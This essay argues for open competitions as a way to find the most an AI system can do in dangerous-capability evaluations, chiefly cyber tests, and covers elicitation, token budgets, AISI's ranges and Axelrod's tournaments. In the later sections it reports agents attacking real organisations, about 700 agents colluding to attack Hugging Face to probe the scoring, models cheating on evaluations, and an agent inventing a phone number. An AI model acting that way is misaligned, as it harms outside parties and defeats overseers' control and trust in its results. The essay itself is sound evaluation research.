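# Open competitions as a way to find the most an AI system can do in dangerous-capability evaluations

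## Why evaluators seek a model's best performance, and what a competition is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers of advanced models run these tests before release, and many have promised to act on the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer commits to tightening security or limiting who may use a model if it reaches a stated level of ability. If a test understates the model's ability, the model could reach that level without the developer taking these precautions.

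In-house evaluation is testing by the developer's own staff or by an evaluator with arranged access. An open competition is a contest or bounty with published rules that people outside the organising body may enter. Hackers, game programmers and software companies have held competitions for decades. Some AI researchers now propose using them to find the most a model can do, because teams that had no part in the original test have sometimes multiplied the same model's score.

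*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds protections. If it fails, the developer infers that it is probably safe to release, but this inference is weak if the evaluators didn't try hard to get the model to succeed.

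The procedure tests what a system can do (capability), not what it would do (propensity). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) separated the two, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) restates the reason: knowing that a system completed a task does little to predict when it will attempt such a task. In a hacking contest, the entrant orders the system to attack a practice target, so a high score is evidence that the system can attack but hardly any evidence that it would do so unasked.

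### Why the average is the wrong number

Suppose a model breaks into a practice server in 5 out of 100 attempts. That is a poor average, but an attacker who can see immediately whether an attempt worked will try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 92% for p = 0.05 and k = 50. The attacker will also use the best software available, whereas an evaluator may have used the default.

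*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes average from best-case performance. Evaluators can estimate the average from a large sample of tasks, but to find the frontier they need to see what a system accomplishes with enough resources to get around incidental obstacles. Standard tests rarely supply those resources. An Anthropic experiment in which AI agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too much to repeat across hundreds of tasks.

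Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success under favourable conditions proves a model can do a task but doesn't show how a typical attempt would go, so they recommend also reporting success per dollar or per number of attempts. Failed attempts also matter because defenders of real networks may notice them.

### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to perform its best on a task. Evaluators can reword the instructions or add a worked example. They can supply tools, such as a web browser or a debugger, and build a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. They can use more computing power, through repeated attempts or a larger token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt). They can also train the model further on similar tasks, though this often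 requires more access than customers have. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) calls these additions "post-training enhancements". The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test result and what the same model achieves with better elicitation.

The best score from an evaluation is a lower bound on what the model can achieve. Evaluators report the model's highest score among the setups they tried, but they want its highest score among all the setups that anyone might build. The setups they tried are a subset of these, so the reported maximum can fall short of the true one but can't exceed it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper ones, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation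 was optimal.

The score bounds the model's capability only if its successes are genuine, meaning that the model did not memorise the answers or find an unintended shortcut. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test, which may be a poor proxy for the real ones.

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) grants in a footnote that failing to find a capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, says the trouble is that evaluators cannot quantify "how hard we tried". Its term "evals gap" also covers the prospect that rigorous safety claims will require more and better tests than exist, though later writers often use the phrase for weak elicitation alone. A contest on existing tasks can help with elicitation, but it does not supply the missing tests.

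METR, another evaluation organisation, turned the problem into a procedure in its elicitation guidelines of March 2024. Evaluators improve the model's setup on one set of tasks and then score it on another, so that they do not tune the setup to the tasks that count. They also sort the failures:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug cuts off the instructions, for instance, or the model hands in an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. Evaluators repair these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
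- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point, have no obvious fix. Evaluators work on them beforehand and let any that remain stand.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on others. Evaluators may repair them in the final test, or treat them like real failures after a reasonable attempt at a general fix.

At the end of an evaluation, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR (2024) suggests checking this by having another team try to beat the score, which is a small competition in itself. It also proposes adding a safety margin to the measured score to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders, especially anyone who steals the model. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

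How much effort evaluators need to make depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators must be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. That may be feasible against amateurs but is doubtful against a state. A system that acts on its own requires even more effort, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found. Developers seldom explain in detail why their efforts are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this criterion because its framework listed prompting, further training and tools without relating them to what an attacker would do.

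### Two underestimates from the early years

People who argue for outside elicitation often cite two cases from 2023 and 2024. The models are now obsolete and the tests far too easy, but the cases are still useful because they have published numbers.

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that the language models current at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, found the format unrealistically hard because the model received a whole program and had to reply with a single string, without reasoning first. Their harness, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and use a debugger, in up to 16 steps per attempt. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows (a common memory error) and from 24% to 76% on "advanced memory corruption".

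InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, solving a puzzle reveals a secret string, called the flag, which is worth points. In 2023, the test's makers reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of the puzzles. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research reached 95% with two OpenAI models together and 92% with GPT-4o alone, as described in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that this work took five weeks.

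The pairs of numbers that people quote are not clean comparisons. The rise from 40% to 92% involves a different model, five attempts per puzzle, and the removal of 15 puzzles that mostly depended on vanished web pages. Both teams, however, also ran the older setup themselves, which makes it possible to hold the model fixed:

| Test and model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | Meta's published result | 5% |
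| | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 20% |
| | Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% |
| | Naptime, 10 attempts | 100% |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | Older harness, 1 attempt | 30% |
| | Older harness, 10 attempts | 50% |
| | Palisade's harness, 5 attempts | 92% |

Repetition alone raised the score somewhat, and the harness accounted for most of the remaining gain. On buffer overflows, the 20% from repetition was all partial credit. When Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade removed their improvements one at a time, the score stayed at 85% or above, so no single improvement explains the high score.

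The memory-corruption figure is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo started at 16% and reached 76% with twenty attempts. Better crash detection, which has nothing to do with the model, doubled the initial score to 32%. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some tasks had an unintended easy solution, and the model reached 55% with that solution removed. In the InterCode test, Palisade's agent sometimes submitted flags from other puzzles, so the model had probably seen part of the test in training. Turtayev and colleagues could not determine how much this affected the result, but they believe the improvement is real.

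Even the corrected tests did not bring out a model's best performance. Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on buffer overflows under Naptime after twenty attempts. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating what the task required, it scored up to 72%.

Models have since improved. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisited hacking puzzles that people given eight hours and 2025 chatbots had almost never solved. An AI agent from spring 2026 solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. Both the model and the harness had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. The harness clearly still matters. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which one model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on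 the harness.

Many published tests would not reveal such a difference. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21% stated whether reasoning mode was on.

### What outsiders add, and what they lack

An invented example shows why several teams tend to beat one. Suppose a month's work on a model leaves a team with a setup that solves 40, 50 or 60 tasks out of 100, each with probability one third. One team averages 50. Of five independent teams, at least one reaches 60 with probability 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%, and the best score averages 58.6. Now suppose the model could solve 80 tasks with a tool that none of these teams would think to build. Even five thousand such teams would not discover this, because their best score could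 not exceed 60, and evaluators might mistake that score for the model's limit. If all five teams start from the same public harness and share its faults, they may do no better than one.

The argument for open entry is therefore that it brings in a variety of teams. Petrov and Volkov propose contests so that results depend less on any single team's assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues argue that independent evaluations often find what internal testers miss while concentrating on known threats. Entrants and developers also have different incentives, since a developer may have to delay a product if its model scores high on a dangerous task, whereas an entrant wins money or reputation for the same score. If human teams attempt the same puzzles, organisers can also compare AI and human performance at little extra cost.

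The main argument for in-house testing over open competitions is that in-house testers have more access. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. In-house testers may also be able to train a model further, or to work with a version that has had no safety training. Contestants using the public version cannot do either. Insiders and outsiders therefore try different setups, and by the lower-bound argument, evaluators should use the better of the two groups' results.

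Competitors also choose whether to enter. For a contest in 2025, Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that specialise in offensive AI, expecting them to want the publicity, and none accepted. Hostile states do not enter. A contest's best score may therefore come from a group that lacks the people whose ability matters most. Publishing a winning method also makes it available to attackers. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except for anything that would alert malicious actors to new forms of attack.

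### Three designs

Competitions differ in what the entrants do, and a result means something different in each case.

In some competitions, entrants improve an AI system. The organiser sets the tasks, and each entrant builds a harness or trains a model to solve as many as possible. Hacking contests with places for AI teams work this way. The winning score is a lower bound on what the winner's model can do, if the successes are genuine. Where entrants choose their own models, the ranking depends on both the quality of the model and the skill of the people who built the harness.

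In other competitions, systems play each other, as in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, poker or the board game Diplomacy. A system's score then depends on which other systems entered. The winner may still be highly exploitable, meaning that it would lose heavily to the opponent best suited to beat it.

In the remaining design, entrants look for flaws. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws in a product, and several AI developers run one for their models. Each valid report shows that a flaw exists, but a lack of reports is much harder to interpret, because the product may be sound, the reward may be too small, or the best finders may be busy elsewhere.

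## In-house testing at the UK AI Security Institute

Outsiders add something only if they find more than good in-house testing would. The strongest public example of such testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Shepparton News reports that the major labs give AISI access to their models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release.

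Developers also let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. But AISI's access can be brief. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days in November 2026.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained CTF puzzles that each test a specific skill. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty, the hardest meant for experts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in a set share of attempts (usually 80%). By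 this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

A real attack takes many steps across several machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Evaluators can count how many steps a model completes, so even a failed attempt gives them some information. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

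### The elicitation protocol

In July 2025 AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist for its own researchers. It covers experiments that try to raise a model's score without retraining it, from rewording prompts to having copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. But its researchers had found that methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over to other models and tasks, which made it hard to build on earlier results.

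A researcher who follows the protocol works roughly like this:

1. Establish a baseline score, choose the type of analysis, and run a small pilot study.
2. Check how far the tasks used to develop a setup differ from those used to score it, and make sure that no answers leak between them.
3. Find and fix egregious failures, and confirm that the model is using its tools properly.
4. Work through the prompting techniques that might help, such as telling the model to reason in steps, until none is left to try.
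5. Report the result in the team's standard format even if the technique failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

AISI also relates its elicitation effort to what particular attackers could do. Attackers differ in how well they can elicit a model, how much computing power they can afford, and how much they know about the subject, which affects whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A score that required an elaborate harness is therefore stronger evidence of what a well-equipped group could do than of what an amateur could do.

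The checklist helps most with mistakes people already know how to recognise, such as a broken tool or a leaked answer, but it can't supply a harness design that nobody on the team has thought of. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It has a working group for the more creative side and treats its guidance there as evolving norms. Other institutes are adopting similar procedures. The international network NAAIMES (2026) has published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators that includes elicitation experiments.

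### What a larger budget reveals

For years, letting a model use more tokens mostly raised the cost of an evaluation, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that this changed with the models of November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those usual in the field, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

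The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a model's success rate is S₀ at budget B₀, and each doubling adds d points, then its rate at budget B is

S(B) = S₀ + d × log₂(B / B₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so at the same prices a 1.25-billion-token run could cost up to $1,500. Evaluators would also have to make repeated runs on many tasks.

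Irregular proposes choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is very high with a tiny budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost. It is less suitable for finding a model's best performance, because that includes rare, expensive successes.

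AISI followed this with a larger analysis in the summer. *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled human would need for each of 78 AISI cyber tasks and 211 METR software tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve that task. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

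A fixed budget consequently runs out on the longest tasks first. Suppose that a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens (AISI says only that such tasks cost "millions") and that the model could solve every task below if it had enough:

| Human time | Tokens needed, power 0.7 | Tokens needed, power 1.0 | Result with 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.8 million | 0.5 million | Solved |
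| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million | Solved |
| 8 hours | 8.6 million | 16 million | Cut off |
| 20 hours | 16 million | 40 million | Cut off |

The evaluator would record that the model handles one-hour tasks and fails at eight-hour ones, but with 50 million tokens the same model would solve all four. Similarly, no model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour range, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

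Individual tasks can differ greatly from this trend. In May, AISI had only six narrow tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work.

AISI's time-horizon estimates depend heavily on the token budget. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Evaluators who fix the budget to keep results comparable may therefore underestimate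 both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

More tokens help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### How the ranges fell

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that it solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. Its average attempt got through 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, and it was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Later models then beat AISI's harder ranges:

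| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| | | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| | | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
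| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Between April and May, Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of the same model. The number of full solves on The Last Ones doubled, though ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. A test of an early version can miss abilities that the developer adds before or after release, however well the evaluators elicit the abilities it already has.

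The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with a planted route in for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy, the range in the December results, had no planted route and stronger security controls. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer.

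*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results don't show whether the model would get past defenders who were trying to stop it, and better elicitation on this range wouldn't show that either. A model that succeeds every time can't score higher, so AISI needs a harder test before a better harness could make any visible difference except to speed and cost.

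### How much of the gap money can close

In the early tests of 2023 and 2024, repeated attempts raised scores somewhat, but better harnesses produced most of the gain. AISI's figures suggest that extra spending now closes more of the elicitation gap. When the institute tested GPT-5.5 on its six longest puzzles with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, with no need for a better method.

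This weakens arguments for outside elicitation that rest on older models, which couldn't do much with a large budget. We still don't know what fraction of the gap remains, because AISI has not published a comparison in which outside teams tried to beat its scores on the same tasks with the same models and budgets. Even AISI's budget experiments involved some engineering. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the history of each attempt, and Irregular did something similar. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of the harness and the model.

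There is also direct evidence that AISI's in-house testing does not find everything a model can do. AISI deliberately uses a simple harness for its time-horizon estimates and acknowledges that models would score higher with a stronger one. In November 2024, it offered outsiders a bounty for new evaluations and harnesses, so it evidently thought they might have useful ideas.

Some obstacles require a person's help, whatever the budget. An agent may be able to do a task but get stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Kapoor and colleagues, who include AISI researchers, recommend open-world evaluations for such cases. Evaluators give an agent one long task in a real setting, help when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, and then read the record of what it did.

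In Kapoor and colleagues' first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, for $25. Checking on Apple's review for the next ten days cost about $975 more. People intervened four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. An automated test might have counted any of these problems as a failure. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it and that it could ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs, since otherwise it might have avoided asking and done worse.

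The approach has its own drawbacks. One run isn't enough to rank models, other researchers may be unable to reproduce it, and human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify the ability they are measuring, do dry runs, document every intervention and publish the logs. They also recommend monitoring the agent as it works. In their trial, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, and they found out only later, when they read the logs.

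### One team, private tasks

At current prices, twelve attempts on the range cost about $2,000, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt. Building the range took five months, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. An institute that wants tests models can't yet beat will have to put most of its effort into building new ones, which leaves less for trying unusual setups on the old ones.

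The results also depend on what one team decides to build. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The same model solved AISI's Zero Energy, which follows many of the recommended practices for cyber defence, in every completed run. The two findings are compatible because the targets were different, but someone who read only the first would think a careful company could protect itself rather better than someone who read only the second.

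AISI keeps its cyber tasks private, which helps prevent developers from training on them. But privacy also prevents outsiders from trying to beat AISI's scores, the check METR recommends, or looking for unintended shortcuts in the tasks. Shortcuts are a practical concern, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Containment

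To find out what a model can do for a capable attacker, AISI gave agents internet access and turned off the filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI found no resulting harm, but it credits human vigilance with preventing harm in some cases. It had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran, and it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

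OpenAI had a larger failure the same month, when agents in one of its hacking evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

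AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. Even with several teams working on this and support from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI needed about two months to resume most of its testing. A competition that gave outsiders similarly unrestricted models would need comparable precautions wherever entrants ran them, or would have to make all entrants work on the organiser's machines.

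## Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played a simple game, the prisoner's dilemma, against each other. Academics entered the first, and computer hobbyists joined them for the second. Axelrod reported the results in two 1980 papers, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and in a book, *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The scores from both tournaments and the entrants' code from the second survive, so researchers have been able to test how much the winner's success depended on the other entries and on the rules.

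### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Axelrod awarded these points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | You 0, other 5 |
| You defect | You 5, other 0 | 1 point each |

You earn more by defecting whatever the other player does. If they cooperate, you get 5 points instead of 3, and if they defect, you get 1 instead of 0. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Steady cooperation must also earn more than taking turns exploiting each other, which here would average 2.5 points per player per round.

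In the iterated version, the same two players meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier moves. If they know which move is last, they have no reason to cooperate on it, and therefore none on the move before, and so on back to the start. If they don't know when the match will end, this argument fails and cooperation can be in a player's interest.

Tit for Tat is a strategy that cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. In the match below it plays Tester, which defects on the first move and then cooperates if the other player defects in return. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the points are in brackets.

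| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | C (0) | D (5) | C (3) | C (3) | C (3) | 14 |
| Tester | D (5) | C (0) | C (3) | C (3) | C (3) | 14 |

Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it scores 5 points against a cooperating player only when responding to that player's earlier defection. It also never finishes more than 5 points behind. Axelrod ranked programs by their average points over all matches, so a program could win the tournament without winning a single match.

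### What the entrants supplied

For the first tournament, Axelrod recruited mostly people who had published on game theory. He received 14 entries from five disciplines and added Random, a program that cooperates half the time. Every program played a game of 200 moves against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 points in a game, and two that always defected would each score 200.

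Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points. It was the simplest program in the contest. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect, ignoring the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs did well largely because they scored about 600 points against each other and there were enough of them for this to raise their averages.

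Axelrod then looked for programs that would have outscored Tit for Tat against the same opponents, and found at least three. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to prospective entrants as a sample submission, but nobody entered it. Another had won a preliminary tournament that most entrants had read about. The third was a modified version of Downing, an entry that estimates how the other player responds to it and then picks the most profitable reply. Downing came tenth because it began by assuming that its opponents would not respond at all. With a more optimistic initial assumption, it would have won by a large margin.

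The first tournament therefore did not find the best program even against the programs entered in it. Researchers had already studied Tit for Tat for years, and it had come second in the preliminary tournament, so outsiders did not discover it. Their entries gave Axelrod the varied set of opponents he needed to see how any strategy would do.

The second tournament gives better evidence for open entry. Axelrod sent his analysis of the first to everyone who wanted to enter, and advertised in magazines for users of small computers. He received 62 entries from six countries, including one from a ten-year-old. To stop programs from exploiting a known last move, he announced that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median match length of 200 moves. He then drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.

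Anyone could have entered Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th. Two entries based on the improved Downing finished in the bottom half.

The forgiving programs did poorly because some entrants had read Axelrod's advice to be forgiving and written programs to exploit anyone who followed it. One of these, Tester, soon starts to defect on every other move against a program that doesn't retaliate. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and averages about 1.5 points a move while Tester averages about 4. Tit for Tat retaliates immediately after each defection, which makes Tester go back to cooperating. Another entry, Tranquilizer, cooperates for a dozen moves or more before it begins to defect occasionally.

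Axelrod's analysis had recommended strategies with a serious weakness, which two outside entries, Tranquilizer and Tester, exposed. They finished 27th and 46th, so an organiser who looked only at the top of the table would have missed the most informative entries.

### From "won" to "best"

Axelrod proved that no strategy is best in every setting, but he called Tit for Tat very robust. When he changed the mix of opponents in six ways, Tit for Tat won five of the resulting tournaments and came second in the other. He also simulated a series of tournaments in which successful programs became more common, and it kept its lead for a thousand rounds.

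Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran programs working again and tested this claim more thoroughly. They ran the second tournament 25,000 times, since many of the programs make random choices, and then added strategies from a modern library. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed the scores of the first tournament. Tit for Tat's success varied greatly:

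| Tournament | How Tit for Tat did |
|---|---|
| Second tournament, rerun | Won 63% of runs |
| With one extra program | Won 85% of versions |
| With two extra programs | Won 72% |
| With three extra programs | Won 61% |
| With four extra programs | Won 75% |
| With all 209 extra programs | Finished outside the top 16 |
| First tournament, in two stages | Won 11% of versions |
| First tournament, ranked by matches won | Came last |

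Axelrod ran his tournament only once, and different random numbers could easily have produced another winner. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won 31% of the reruns. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can break out of a run of mutual defections, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. The program that came second in 1980 fell to 12th after Knight and colleagues fixed a bug that let it carry a count over from one match to the next. They couldn't tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

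Tit for Tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If two copies are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. A second mistake can leave them both defecting. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program came only tenth but still beat Tit for Tat. They warn that this test isn't entirely fair, because many entrants would have written different programs if they had known about the errors.

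In the field of 272 programs, 11 of the top 16 were strategies that researchers had trained by computer. They ranked high partly because of the opponents they had trained against. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports that a series of such strategies learned by playing against 170 others, many of which were presumably also in this field. Contests with hidden test scenarios try to reduce this advantage. Glynatsi and colleagues ran about 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn at random from 195 strategies. Winners of earlier tournaments no longer ranked near the top, and no single strategy did well everywhere.

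The 11% figure comes from a different format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners play a final. The program that had come second in 1980, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, won 30% of these tournaments. The scores suggest that an end-of-match trick often decided the finals. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat Tit for Tat by 600 to 595, which is what happens if it cooperates for 198 moves and then defects twice:

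198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600, against 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595.

This works only if a program knows when the match will end, so the result provides little evidence about matches of unknown length. The ranking by matches won is even weaker evidence, because Axelrod told entrants to collect as many points as possible. They would presumably have written different programs if the goal had been to win matches.

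### Strategies that came from algebra

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a new family of strategies by mathematics. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous move can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores. One kind, called extortionate, guarantees its user a fixed multiple of the other player's gains. With Axelrod's points, the rule is

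(own average − 1) = χ × (other's average − 1),

where 1 is the score for mutual defection and χ (chi) is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses. To enforce χ = 3, the extortioner can cooperate with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after only the extortioner cooperated
- 7/26 after only the other player cooperated
- 0 after both defected

Against a player that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates on 7/11 of its moves. It averages 41/11 points (about 3.73), and its victim averages 21/11 (about 1.91). The extortioner's gain above 1 point is 2.73, three times the victim's 0.91. The victim can't do better by defecting, because any fall in its own gain comes with a fall three times as large in the extortioner's.

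Three decades of tournaments had not brought these strategies to researchers' attention, and tournament scores alone would have given little reason to study them. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other forever. An extortioner also averages only 1 against Tit for Tat, which keeps the two players' long-run averages equal, because the formula allows equal averages only at 1. Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies in the wider Press–Dyson family usually do badly in tournaments, although a generous strategy from that family came first when Knight and colleagues added a small set of newer strategies to Axelrod's field.

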